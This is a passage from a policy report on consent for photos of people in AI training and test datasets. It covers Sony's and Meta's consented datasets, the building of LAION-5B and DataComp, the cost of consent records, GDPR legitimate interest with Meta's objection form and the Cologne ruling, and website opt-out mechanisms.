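Meta had collected new recordings for its own fairness dataset two years earlier. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. In each video, the participant answers one of five set questions or reads a passage from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. It would be much harder for an impostor to find a video of a stranger reading that passage than to steal a stranger's photo.

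Meta describes how people consented in much less detail than Sony does. Porgali and colleagues write that participants explicitly consented to research use and can withdraw at any time. Meta AI's *Casual Conversations v2 dataset* page gives an email address for removal requests. But Xiang and colleagues point out that Meta does not explain how it obtained the consent.

The permitted uses are also unclear. According to Porgali and colleagues, participants agreed to let Meta use their data "in assessing fairness of AI models". Yet the licence also allows some model training, as long as developers don't train on labels such as age, gender and disability. Unless the form mentioned training, the licence allows more than participants agreed to. Sony has a smaller mismatch in the other direction, because its invitation mentioned developing and evaluating AI but its licence allows little except testing.

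### Photo archives with older releases

Commercial archives could be a cheaper source of consented images because they already hold signed releases for many of their pictures, though most of these releases were written for advertising and publishing. The trade magazine Inside Imaging noted that typical model releases rarely mention collecting biometric data.

In March 2022 Getty Images (2022), one of the largest photo agencies, announced a new model release to fill this gap. The technology site Input quoted wording in which models agree that others may alter their images and use them to develop machine learning and "other technologies". This is consent to AI training, but far less specific than Sony's, because models who sign do not know which companies will use their images or what they will train. In a privacy notice for models, Getty Images limits algorithm training to people who signed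 a special release. The notice lists developing facial recognition tools as a separate purpose, without repeating that condition.

The new form doesn't help with pictures taken before it existed. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, the archive owner Creatphotos complained in *The current expectation for AI-specific release language for Data is diabolical* that buyers expected AI-specific releases even for photos from before 2022. Creatphotos had 25,312 fashion and lifestyle pictures to sell and no such releases, and blurred the faces to get around the problem.

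This is one undated post by a frustrated seller, so it can't show how many buyers make the same demand. But it does show that some developers ask for specific consent when they buy pictures openly, and that the seller chose to blur the faces rather than ask the models to sign again. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023), Sony researchers Andrews, Zhao and colleagues doubt that blurring is enough. They cite experiments in which software recognised people from the rest of their bodies at better than chance rates. They also warn that mapping facial features to blur them may itself break the Illinois law. Blurred pictures are also of little use to a developer who wants to train a model on faces.

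### What the datasets are used for

Developers mostly use datasets built with consent to test models that they trained on other images. Sony's licence allows training only for methods that detect or reduce bias. It also forbids users from trying to identify participants or testing systems for policing or emotion recognition.

Xiang and colleagues tested existing systems on eight tasks, such as finding faces and deciding whether two photos show the same person. The systems tended to work best for people who were under 30, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and worst for people who were over 50, had darker skin or had African ancestry. The pattern varied between systems and sometimes reversed.

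The detailed labels helped explain some of the differences. RetinaFace, a program that finds faces, did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he", partly because it had trouble with bald heads. Three face-matching programs did better on people who use "he", which the researchers traced to the greater variety of hairstyles among people who use "she". A developer could therefore fix the bias in face matching by making the programs less sensitive to hair, without collecting more pictures of women.

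In another case, the consented photos cast doubt on an apparent bias. Software that finds people in images seemed to do better on darker skin in FHIBE, but better on lighter skin in FACET, a dataset made without consent from the people shown. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at FHIBE images showing most of the body, one widely used detector showed no significant difference by skin tone. Much of the gap probably came from how people were standing or what was hiding them.

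They also tested two older models that connect pictures with text. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, sometimes guessed "prostitute" or "drug dealer" when the researchers asked what a person's job was. When they asked what crime someone had committed, which no photo of this kind could reveal, it gave more offensive answers about people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry.

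Scraped photos can't easily support analysis by age or ancestry, because researchers have to guess these details about people they have never contacted. Participants who consent can report the details themselves. But if researchers divide the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) by pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone together, half of the 1,234 groups have only nine images or fewer.

### Whether paid consent is free and informed

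Of the images in Sony's FHIBE dataset, 71.5% come from lower-middle-income countries, and the median participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage. Andrews and colleagues accept that payment can act as an inducement when someone takes part out of need. They cite an earlier attempt to reduce racial bias in face data by approaching homeless people of colour. By this reasoning, Sony's generous rates made it harder for poor participants to refuse.

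Paying participants less would not have made their consent freer. It would only have given them less money for the same photos. The more serious worry is that participants are paid once for a risk that lasts as long as copies of the photos exist. Sony's withdrawal rule helps, because someone who joined when money was short can leave later without repaying anything, but it helps less once other people have downloaded the photos.

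There is also reason to doubt that every participant understood the form. All the project materials were in English, and vendors tested participants' English with three multiple-choice questions. Participants had to answer at least two correctly. In one question, they had to choose a word similar in meaning to "significant" from three options. If all the questions had three options, someone guessing at random would have a 26% chance of passing, or 45% with the second attempt that Sony allowed. Even passing without guessing shows only a basic vocabulary. A few questions about what would happen to the photos would have tested understanding of the form directly.

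Nobody can foresee every later use of a published photo, as Sony acknowledged in its warning about deepfakes. Sony therefore kept the permitted purpose narrow. Andrews and colleagues also describe "dynamic consent", in which researchers contact participants again and let them decide on each new use. This would suit a few thousand people with working email addresses, but researchers would have to keep in touch with them for years.

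Consent for a narrow purpose limits what researchers can share. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of chat histories, researchers paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload years of conversations. They decided not to publish the conversations because details of people's lives could identify them even without names, and because participants had agreed to research but not to publication. Other scientists therefore can't reuse the data, but the researchers kept to what participants had agreed to.

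Individual consent also can't protect people outside the dataset. Andrews and colleagues discuss a study that trained software to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces. The researchers got informed consent from their participants, but the software could help the Chinese government watch Uyghurs who took no part in the study.

### Who agrees to take part

People who agree to sell their photos differ from people whose photos end up on the web. The table compares Sony's and Meta's datasets with COCO, a widely used web-scraped collection. Its regional figures are estimates.

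| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent from people shown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share from Africa | 44.7% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Share from Europe | 4.4% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Share from North America | 6.0% | 7.7% | 48.3% |
| Share from high-income countries | 11.5% | 7.7% | 89.1% |
| Visual diversity score | 69.6 | 41.9 | 86.2 |

Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers of people across 50 combinations of age, pronoun and ancestry, but ended up with too many young people and people with African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people. Its rules also excluded children and anyone who could not read English. Requiring consent affects who is in a dataset, but scraping has its own strong bias towards rich countries. A company that recruits people can see who is missing and offer them more money, although Sony found that higher pay may also attract impostors.

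The last row of the table shows the Vendi score, which is higher when the images in a collection differ more from one another. A lack of variety is harder for recruiters to fix. Participants usually stand close to the camera, in the middle of the picture. Meta's videos vary least because they mostly show a head and shoulders indoors. In many tasks, existing systems did better on FHIBE than on scraped test images, probably because FHIBE's pictures are easier. A developer who tested only on consented photos might overestimate how well a system would handle a crowded street.

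### Whether small datasets can replace large ones

A test dataset doesn't have to be large. A thousand randomly chosen photos are enough to measure a success rate of about 90% to within two percentage points. Training an image model usually takes millions of photos or more, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that getting consent at their prices is still expensive at that scale. They call for research into cheaper methods and hope later projects can save money by reusing their procedures.

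Some developers have trained image generators on licensed pictures. Adobe trained Firefly largely on its own stock-photo library, which requires releases from recognisable people. Many of those people signed before image generators existed, so their releases did not specifically mention this use.

In 2023, researchers tested a cheaper source by training an image generator, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million Flickr images with Creative Commons licences. Human judges rated its largest version about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, a leading open model from 2022, although CommonCanvas's training set was about 3% as large. This is good evidence that developers can use far fewer pictures than they usually scrape. But the photos came from the same Yahoo release as MegaFace's, and there is no record that the people in them consented.

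## What consent records would require for web-scraped datasets

Unlike Sony, compilers of web-scraped datasets start with photos, or links to photos, and would have to find the people in them afterwards. The detailed published accounts of how LAION-5B and DataComp were built show how hard that would be.

### Building LAION-5B and DataComp

LAION, a non-profit research group, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe the process:

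1. Software searched the archived pages for images with alt-text, the short description that a page provides for people who can't see the picture.
2. About 300 small cloud computers downloaded the images.
3. The software discarded very small files and captions of fewer than five characters.
4. The AI model CLIP scored how well each caption matched its image, and the software dropped the poor matches. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.
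5. LAION published links, captions and scores for the remaining 5.85 billion pairs, but not the images.

No one ever contacted the people in the pictures. The University of Washington's human-subjects office told the team it didn't need an ethics review because the data was public and the team was not intervening with those people.

Schuhmann and colleagues also answered a question about consent in a standard questionnaire about their dataset. They wrote that they had followed each site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and that users had therefore consented to the crawling of their sites. LAION thus claimed permission only from websites, and acknowledged that "those depicted in the photograph might not have given their consent to its upload".

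DataComp is a competition in which researchers try to select the best training data from CommonPool, a shared pool of image-caption pairs. To build the pool, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (*DataComp*, 2023) started with 88 billion pairs from Common Crawl, tried to download about 40 billion and succeeded with 16.8 billion. They removed about 19% as sexual or otherwise unsafe, took out copies of test images, and kept a random 12.8 billion of the rest. For each pair they published a link, a caption and technical data, including the position of any face their software had detected. Their download tool blurs those faces unless the user turns this off.

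Gadre and colleagues did not notify anyone either. They also pointed to robots.txt when addressing consent, but *How do data owners say no?* found that 60% of the pairs from CommonPool's 50 largest web domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

### From a link to a signature

To give everyone in such a dataset a consent record, a compiler would first have to find the people in it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, ran detection software on an earlier LAION dataset. A manual check of 200 images found that the software had missed at least one person in 7.5% of them and had labeled something that wasn't human as a person in another 10%. CommonPool's face detector missed a clearly visible face in about one in ten of the images that had one. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, the audit that found the résumés, estimated that 100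 to 119 million CommonPool images contain faces that the detector missed. The compiler wouldn't ask those people for consent or know that their records were missing.

Most pictures don't come with a name. The audit's researchers examined 854 images with faces that the detector had missed, and found a name in the caption or the picture in only 52, or 6%. Missed faces tend to be small, so names may be more common with portraits. A name in a caption may also belong to the photographer or to someone else mentioned on the page. To identify most people in the pictures without names, the compiler would need face recognition.

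Contact details are rarer still. Software flagged email addresses in about 16,000 of 12.8 million CommonPool captions, or one in 800, and some of those were false alarms. The compiler could contact the uploader instead, but *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) notes that the people in public Flickr photos typically didn't take the photos themselves. Foreigners took most of the photos it analysed from African countries, and they may have no way to reach the people they photographed. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the audit's sample no longer worked, about two years after the creators had downloaded every image. Even if a message arrived, it would ask the recipient to confirm their identity to an unknown organisation, and they might delete it as a scam.

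Anyone who replied would then have to prove their identity and age. Of the 854 images, 48 clearly showed a child under 13, so a parent would have to sign, and the compiler would have to verify the parent's identity. Faulty forms would rule out some of the rest, as they did for Sony.

A group photo needs the agreement of everyone in it. Girrbach and colleagues' software found an average of 1.9 people in each image that showed anyone, and up to 55 in a single image. If half of all people agreed, independently of one another, whoever compiled the dataset could keep half the pictures of one person but only a quarter of the pictures of two. It would also be hard to tell people what they were agreeing to. Researchers have used LAION's datasets to train image generators, to study faces and to help control invasive species. A form that covered all these purposes in advance would have to be so broad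 that people would learn little from it.

The compiler must also connect each record to every copy of the picture. A web address stops working when the picture moves, and a fingerprint of the exact file changes when someone resizes the picture. Software can look for near-copies, but the program that Gadre and colleagues used found only about 80% of them in a standard test. The number of copies also depends on how similar two pictures must be to count as copies. When Gadre and colleagues removed duplicates from a pool of 128 million image-text pairs, a strict definition of a duplicate left 99.8 million pairs and a loose one left 29.6 million.

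Withdrawing consent would be the least reliable step. As with MegaFace, deleting the original photo breaks the dataset's link to it but doesn't remove copies that researchers have already downloaded. People have downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. When LAION took its dataset offline in 2023, it could only ask users to stop using it and delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

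Models trained on the data are even harder to recall. Stanford researchers recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that the AI company Runway had recently removed one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. The removal stopped new downloads from that page but did not affect copies people already had.

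### What the paperwork would cost

If 23% of CommonPool's 12.8 billion image-text pairs show a person, the share reported for the Tiny Images dataset, about 2.9 billion images would need records. The Department of Justice allowed six minutes and $1.20 per picture for Section 2257 records. At that rate, CommonPool's records would take 294 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 147,000 people, and cost $3.5 billion, not including the cost of finding the people pictured.

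There are better estimates than 23%. The audit tested two face detectors on 100,000 CommonPool images. One found faces in about 19% and the other in about 25%, though the higher figure includes many false alarms, such as cartoons. Correcting the higher figure with the error rates that Gadre and colleagues measured gives about 21%. Girrbach and colleagues looked for people, whether or not their faces were visible, and found them in 107.5 million of 375.7 million images, or 29%. They used a different dataset drawn from the same web archive.

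The estimated number of consent records depends more on whether we count people or pictures than on the share of pictures that show people. Each record covers one person, and at the rate Girrbach and colleagues found, people would appear 6.8 billion times in CommonPool.

| Assumption | Records | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% of images show a face | 2.7 billion | 269 million | $3.2 billion |
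| 23% show a person | 2.9 billion | 294 million | $3.5 billion |
| 29% show a person | 3.7 billion | 366 million | $4.4 billion |
| One record each time a person appears | 6.8 billion | 681 million | $8.2 billion |
| Best 1.4 billion pairs only, 23% show a person | 322 million | 32 million | $386 million |

The last row may be the most realistic, because developers don't need the whole pool. Gadre and colleagues trained a better model on 1.4 billion well-chosen pairs than on all 12.8 billion. A developer could select the useful pictures first and seek consent only for those.

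The other assumptions are weaker. The Department of Justice used a wage of $10 an hour in 2008, which is too low now, but software could do much of the clerical work for less. One agreement could also cover many pictures of the same person. In its sample, the audit found about 113,000 pairs that mentioned one of some 46,000 well-known people, which suggests an average of around 2,500 pairs per person in the full dataset. Private individuals probably appear far less often, and they would be the hardest to find.

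At the $156 per person that Sony paid its vendors, 100 million people would cost $15.6 billion. That figure leaves out the cost of finding people, since Sony's participants came forward themselves, and this cost could easily exceed all the other costs.

Training a model on the data costs far less. The largest training run in the DataComp competition takes about 40,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $80,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The lowest estimate in the table is more than 4,000 times that. The biggest technology companies could afford it, but volunteers and university researchers could not, so a consent requirement might leave large-scale scraping to those companies.

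### Identifying strangers in order to ask them

Collecting the records would create a new privacy problem. LAION-5B lets a stranger find a picture of someone, but usually not that person's name and address. A compiler who traced everyone in the dataset would hold their names, contact details and proof of identity, all linked to their faces. Tracing them would probably require building a face search engine similar to Clearview's.

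In Illinois, the compiler of a web-scraped dataset might have to break the law by scanning people's faces without a release to identify the people it needs to ask for one.

To keep people who refused out of the next dataset, the compiler would have to recognise them in new pictures, which would require keeping a face scan or something similar. This would give them a further reason to object, because refusing would keep the people who cared most about their privacy on file.

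CommonPool already has a small version of this problem. Its creators published the coordinates of each detected face so that users could blur it, but according to the audit, the same coordinates make it easy to crop and collect the faces.

An outside record-keeper could reduce the risk by holding the names and telling developers only whether a picture was cleared, but someone would still have to identify the people in it. Collecting consent when someone takes or uploads a photo would be much safer, because the people involved often know one another. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against tracing people in old photos than against asking for consent to new ones.

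### Blurring, removing or replacing people

Developers could avoid the identification problem by training on pictures in which nobody is recognisable. This seems to do little harm to models that only need to recognise objects. Gadre and colleagues trained models on the same pictures with and without blurred faces. Blurring reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 20.9% to 19.6% with one selection of training data, and from 28.7% to 28.2% with another. The average score across all their tests fell by 0.3 percentage points in both cases. The training runs were small, so the loss could differ for a large model.

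Blurring faces only partly protects people. It doesn't hide faces that the detector missed or names in captions, and users can turn it off. Models trained on the blurred pictures could still guess people's race and gender much better than chance.

Removing every picture that shows a person would protect people better. If 29% of CommonPool's images show people, about 9 billion images would remain. Schuhmann and colleagues' experiments suggest that the reduced quantity should not matter much. With the same amount of training, a model trained on 2 billion LAION images scored 75.4% on ImageNet, compared with 73.9% for one trained on 400 million.

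Removing images of people from a dataset would matter a great deal for some uses. OpenAI removed them from the training data for the public version of GLIDE, an early image generator, and the model could not draw people. Blurring faces would probably have a similar effect on a model's ability to draw them, and Gadre and colleagues say they don't expect generators trained on CommonPool to produce recognisable faces. Systems that detect pedestrians or describe family photos also need to learn what people look like.

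Others can also reverse the removal. LAION's volunteers further trained the public version of GLIDE on LAION-5B to restore its ability to draw people. One of their versions used about 25 million image-text pairs, less than 1% of the dataset.

Synthetic faces might let a model learn about people without using anyone's real face. Schuhmann and colleagues proposed replacing the faces in LAION-5B with generated ones, but in 2022 the work was still in progress and they reported no results. The face generator would need to learn from real faces, although a developer could perhaps use a smaller set collected with consent. The generator might also reproduce some of the faces it was trained on. The audit cites research that extracted near-identical copies of training images from two well-known image generators.

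For a model that sorts products or identifies plants, a developer should simply blur or remove people. Consent matters most for models that generate or analyse people, because their performance depends most on real pictures of people.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The strongest arguments for consent records come from pictures that should never have been in a dataset. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that LAION-5B contained links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with CLIP before publishing the dataset, but missed these images.

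LAION withdrew the dataset and compared it with lists of web addresses and image fingerprints from child-protection organisations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reported that LAION removed 2,236 links, which is about one in every 2.6 million. LAION released the cleaned version as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

A strict consent requirement would have excluded these images, because a child cannot consent to abuse and no genuine record could exist. But it would also have excluded more than a billion ordinary pictures of people whom nobody had asked. LAION could have checked the lists before the first release, which takes far less work than obtaining consent and doesn't require anyone to identify the children.

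The lists contain only material that investigators already know about. A developer can catch some of the rest by leaving out all sexual images. LAION labelled about 3% of its images as sexual but left them in so that users could decide whether to exclude them. Gadre and colleagues removed such images from CommonPool, using software that agreed with human labels 97.4% of the time. Some abuse images would still get through at that error rate, but the check is automatic and can run on every picture.

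### Family photos of Brazilian children

The 170 photos of Brazilian children that Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B are a better argument for consent records. They were mostly ordinary family pictures, such as one of a girl with her newborn sister. They were legal, so they would not appear on any list of abuse images. The families had often posted them willingly, but nobody had asked the families about AI training. Requiring a parent's written consent would have kept the photos out unless the parents agreed.

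Blocking children's websites would not have helped much. The audit checked 315 pairs from sites in US children's privacy programmes, and only 14 showed a child's face. In a separate random sample of 100,000 images, it found 48 young children whose faces the detector had missed. At that rate, the 12.8 million pairs that contained the 14 faces would include about 6,000 more such children. Families post their photos on blogs and photo-sharing sites, which a block on children's sites would not cover.

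The most effective cheap measure is to remove every picture in which software detects a face. This would also remove most pictures of adults, so it suits only developers who don't need pictures of people. Developers could use age-estimation software to remove only the pictures of children, but its estimates may be unreliable, according to the audit. A developer who needs pictures of children could instead recruit families and ask the parents for consent, much as Sony recruited adults and asked for their consent.

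### Pornography made by deception

Consent records are unreliable when a producer has deceived or pressured the people who signed them. The website Girls Do Porn recruited young women through modelling advertisements and falsely promised them that their videos would not appear online. The women signed contracts, but in January 2020 a California judge ruled the contracts invalid and awarded 22 of the women nearly $13 million. The technology site Motherboard reported that people making AI-generated pornography had built training datasets from videos by Girls Do Porn and Czech Casting, another producer accused of coercion.

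Girls Do Porn could have given developers a signed contract for each woman, so a rule that required only a contract would have allowed the studio's videos into datasets. The rule would have had to make developers contact the women directly and ask them about AI training. Many would presumably have refused and explained why. Someone would also have had to enforce the rule, because the hobbyists who built these datasets were unlikely to ask for consent.

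Once a court has exposed a producer, developers can easily block its name, its titles and the fingerprints of its videos. Before then, they can protect the victims by leaving pornography out of the training data, since most general image models don't need it. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023) observe in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* that discussions of explicit training data often focus on the people who might see it and give too little thought to those who appear in it, such as sex workers.

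A company that wants to train a model on pornography can't exclude pornography from its dataset. The company would have far fewer people to contact than LAION would, and studios should already have the performers' names on file under Section 2257. Asking each performer directly would be expensive, but a signed form from the studio can't show whether the studio lied to the performer.

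## Opt-outs for people and for websites

A developer that can't ask everyone in a dataset for permission can still let them refuse. Under an opt-out, the developer may use data unless someone objects, so it doesn't have to find people, but anyone who objects has to come forward.

A person can object to the use of a photo that shows them, and a website or rights holder can object to anyone copying the file. These objections are often unrelated. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers is protecting its articles and the chance to sell them. It may later license its archive, including photos of people who would have refused, to a developer.

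### Legitimate interest in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, including photos of recognisable people. Consent is one of six grounds. A company that relies on consent must keep proof, because Article 7 requires it to show that each person agreed.

Most scrapers could not produce that proof. In *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing*, the French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), concludes that valid consent often seems impossible to obtain for data collected online. It tells developers who collect such data to find a more suitable legal basis.

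They usually choose legitimate interest, which has three conditions:

1. The developer needs a lawful purpose. Building an AI system to sell can count.
2. The data must be necessary for that purpose. CNIL's example is software that works out how a body is positioned, which may need photos of people if anonymous or synthetic pictures aren't good enough.
3. The harm to people's interests and rights must not outweigh the purpose, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

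The developer makes this assessment itself, and a regulator or court may review it later. The developer's file therefore contains an argument about people in general but no evidence that any individual agreed.

People get notice and a right to object, but neither guarantees much to someone in a scraped photo. CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026) gives developers at most a month to inform people whose data they obtained from elsewhere. If writing to each person would take disproportionate effort, a notice on the developer's website is enough. CNIL applies this exception to researchers who train deepfake software on freely accessible profile photos. To see the notice, the people in those photos would have to come across the website of a laboratory they had never heard of. The exception has a good reason, though, because without it developers would have to intrude further on people's privacy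 by looking up their names and addresses.

The right to object under Article 21 also has limits. A person must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds that override them. A developer may also be unable to tell which pictures show the person objecting. CNIL recommends telling people what extra information would help identify them, which for a photo would probably be another photo.

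In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted an opinion on AI models. It confirmed that legitimate interest can justify training, but only case by case, and it listed safeguards that could weigh in a developer's favour. They include an opt-out that people can use without giving a reason, a delay between collecting data and training on it, and a list where people can register an objection before a scraper collects their data. The board left developers free to choose other safeguards.

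### How Meta's objection form works

The main test of this approach was Meta's plan to train its language model on European adults' public posts. Meta told the Irish regulator, which supervises the company in the EU, about the plan in March 2024, then postponed it that June after regulators and consumer groups objected. The Irish regulator then asked the board for the December opinion, and Meta presented a revised plan.

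Meta's training began on May 27, 2025. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection authority, lists the material as public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions on Facebook and Instagram, including all those from earlier years. Meta excluded private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI.

To object, a user logs in, opens a form and enters an email address. Giving reasons is optional, and Fortune (2025) quoted Meta's promise to honour all objections. The process takes no more than a minute, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026). Meta confirms the objection by email or in the app, so the user has a record of it.

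This is more than Article 21 requires, and it improves on Meta's first attempt in 2024. In *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training*, Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet, accused the company of using deceptive design and vague wording to make that earlier process deliberately cumbersome. HmbBfDI wrote that the newer form did not let users object to training on their conversations with Meta's chatbot, but a copy of the form includes those conversations in what an objection covers.

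The form works well for the person who posted something. Others have a harder time.

| Whose data | How to keep it out of future training |
|---|---|
| An adult's own public posts | Send the form, once for each set of linked accounts |
| A photo of that adult on a friend's public account | Ask the friend to object or to delete the photo |
| A child in a parent's public post | The parent must object or delete the post |
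| Someone in data that Meta collected or bought elsewhere | Send a different form, with more details and supporting documents |

Meta warns in its objection form that it may still use information about people who object if they "appear anywhere in an image shared publicly" by another user. Tobias Judin of the Norwegian data protection authority told the news agency NTB that it is therefore almost impossible to be sure of staying out of the training data, even after deleting both accounts. Judin had already raised the problem of children in Digi.no's *Datatilsynet bekymret over Meta-trening av KI-modeller i Europa*. Meta doesn't train on posts from minors' accounts, but a child whose parents post family pictures can be in the data without having an account.

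The teenager who ended up in MegaFace through an uncle's photos could not have opted out with Meta either, because only the uncle could have filled in the form.

### The Cologne ruling

On May 12, 2025, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began. The court refused on May 23. It had examined the case only summarily, as German courts do in urgent proceedings, and had no time to consult the EU's Court of Justice.

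The judges accepted Meta's commercial interest in building an AI product, which Taylor Wessing (2025) describes as the basis of the company's case. They also accepted that Meta had no equally suitable alternative that would intrude less on its users. Meta had argued that it needed the posts to teach its model regional customs.

The objection form then helped Meta win the balancing test. Users had six weeks between Meta's announcement and the start of training, and the court thought objecting was easy, according to Freshfields (2025), a law firm that found the decision convincing. Users could also make their posts private. Meta promised to remove full names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers from the data, but it did not conceal faces. The court thought removing these identifiers would still reduce the overall risk, as it probably does for text. Removing the name from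 a photo does much less, because face recognition can recover it.

According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court held that users could expect AI training from June 10, 2024, when Meta first announced it. The judges also allowed training on earlier posts, although they could not establish that the people who wrote them had expected it. Someone who posted in 2010 could still object in 2025, but only if they noticed the announcement and could still log in.

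The court's treatment of sensitive data matters most to people who appear in other people's posts. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of information about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters, with exceptions. One covers information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, and the court applied it to public posts. That exception can't justify using a post in which someone mentions a friend's illness. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges assumed that the prohibition takes effect in such cases only when the friend asks for the information to be removed. They weren't certain, and indicated that they would refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

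On this view, people must find out what others have posted about them before the strictest part of the law protects them. The practical argument for the ruling is that no filter can catch every mention of a stranger's illness, so a strict prohibition would rule out most training on public posts. CNIL found a better compromise a year earlier. It also tolerates sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident, but it expects developers to filter such data out beforehand and to delete any they find later, without waiting for a request.

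Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the Cologne decision "unbelievable". A complaint about Meta's practice was still pending before the Irish regulator in November 2026, according to Digi.no. Judin told NTB that consent is the rule of thumb, but that an opt-out may be enough if the data is less sensitive or the model serves an important purpose.

### The EU's proposed amendment

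The EU may settle the question by changing the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would add an Article 88c to the GDPR. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, Article 88c would have stated explicitly that developers can rely on legitimate interest, and given people an unconditional right to object.

Member states at first opposed the new article, as the news service Agence Europe reported in April 2026 in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on October 21, governments agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of the article, now numbered 88bis. The Council of the EU announced the position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to agree on its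 own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate, so the existing GDPR still applies.

Critics and supporters disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, argues in *AI* (2026) that any use of personal data for AI would automatically become lawful. Cornelißen points out in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the balancing test remains, because it is part of legitimate interest. Cornelißen is probably right about the wording, but a law that names AI training as a legitimate interest would make it harder for an individual to win the balancing test. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that courts could read the Commission's version as a presumption that training is lawful.

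The right to object may have become weaker. Article 88bis refers to the existing Article 21, which, as noyb notes, allows an opt-out only in specific cases. If the final law keeps this wording, people will not get the unconditional right that the Commission proposed. Meta could keep honouring every objection, but other developers could ask for reasons and reject objections.

The Council's text also covers sensitive data, with rules much like CNIL's. Developers could not collect it deliberately. If they found some in a training set, they would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

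### How websites refuse

Websites have more ways to refuse than people do, and most are older than generative AI. The oldest is robots.txt, which site owners have used since 1994. An owner can set rules for each crawler by name. For instance, the owner can close the whole site to GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, and leave it open to Google's search crawler. The file works only if a crawler's operator chooses to follow it, because it doesn't block access.

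A robots.txt file covers a site or folder, regardless of who is in the pictures. Flickr controls its own robots.txt, so a person can't use it to keep a Flickr photo out of a dataset, even if they uploaded the photo themselves.

Tags attached to a page or image are more precise, but again the website adds them, not the person pictured. The art site DeviantArt introduced "noai" and "noimageai" tags in 2022. Many researchers build image datasets with the download tool img2dataset, which skips images served with those tags unless the user changes the setting.

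Sites also prohibit scraping in their terms of service, but a simple crawler can't read those terms. That can matter in court, because EU copyright law lets developers copy publicly available works for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that right, and for online works the reservation should be machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg for copying a picture from a photo agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated access. He lost in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that the appeal court found no effective reservation of rights.

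Registries are meant to let rights holders opt out once instead of asking each developer separately. The company Spawning lets rights holders search for their images and add them to a list that developers can check before training. By March 2023 the list covered about 80 million images. Stability AI had by then agreed to leave them out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3, but other developers can ignore the list.

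The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in early 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for AI preferences. Under its drafts, a site could allow search but refuse training by adding a line to robots.txt or a label to each file it sends. The group missed its August 2025 deadline and was still arguing that autumn about what the categories should cover. Even a finished standard would only let sites state a preference, and someone else would have to make developers follow it.

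Large rights holders can also go to court before anyone takes their data. In autumn 2026 several Norwegian media companies won a district court order that prevents Meta from introducing planned new terms for business accounts until a final ruling on whether the terms are lawful. The companies argued that the terms would let Meta scrape every article, picture and video they publish, including those behind a paywall. The order also protects the people in the news photos, but only because their interests happen to match the publishers'.

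### The audit of refusals in DataComp

*How do data owners say no?*, a 2025 audit of DataComp's CommonPool, provides the most detailed evidence on how often developers overlook websites' refusals. The researchers took two random subsets, of 12.8 million and 128 million image-caption pairs, and kept the pairs with English captions whose images they could still download. This left 4.8 million pairs from the smaller subset and 47.7 million from the larger.

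They first looked for refusals attached to individual images. Software searched the captions and any text inside the pictures for copyright notices, and checked the hidden data that cameras and editing programs store in image files.

| Where the notice was | Images in the smaller subset | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
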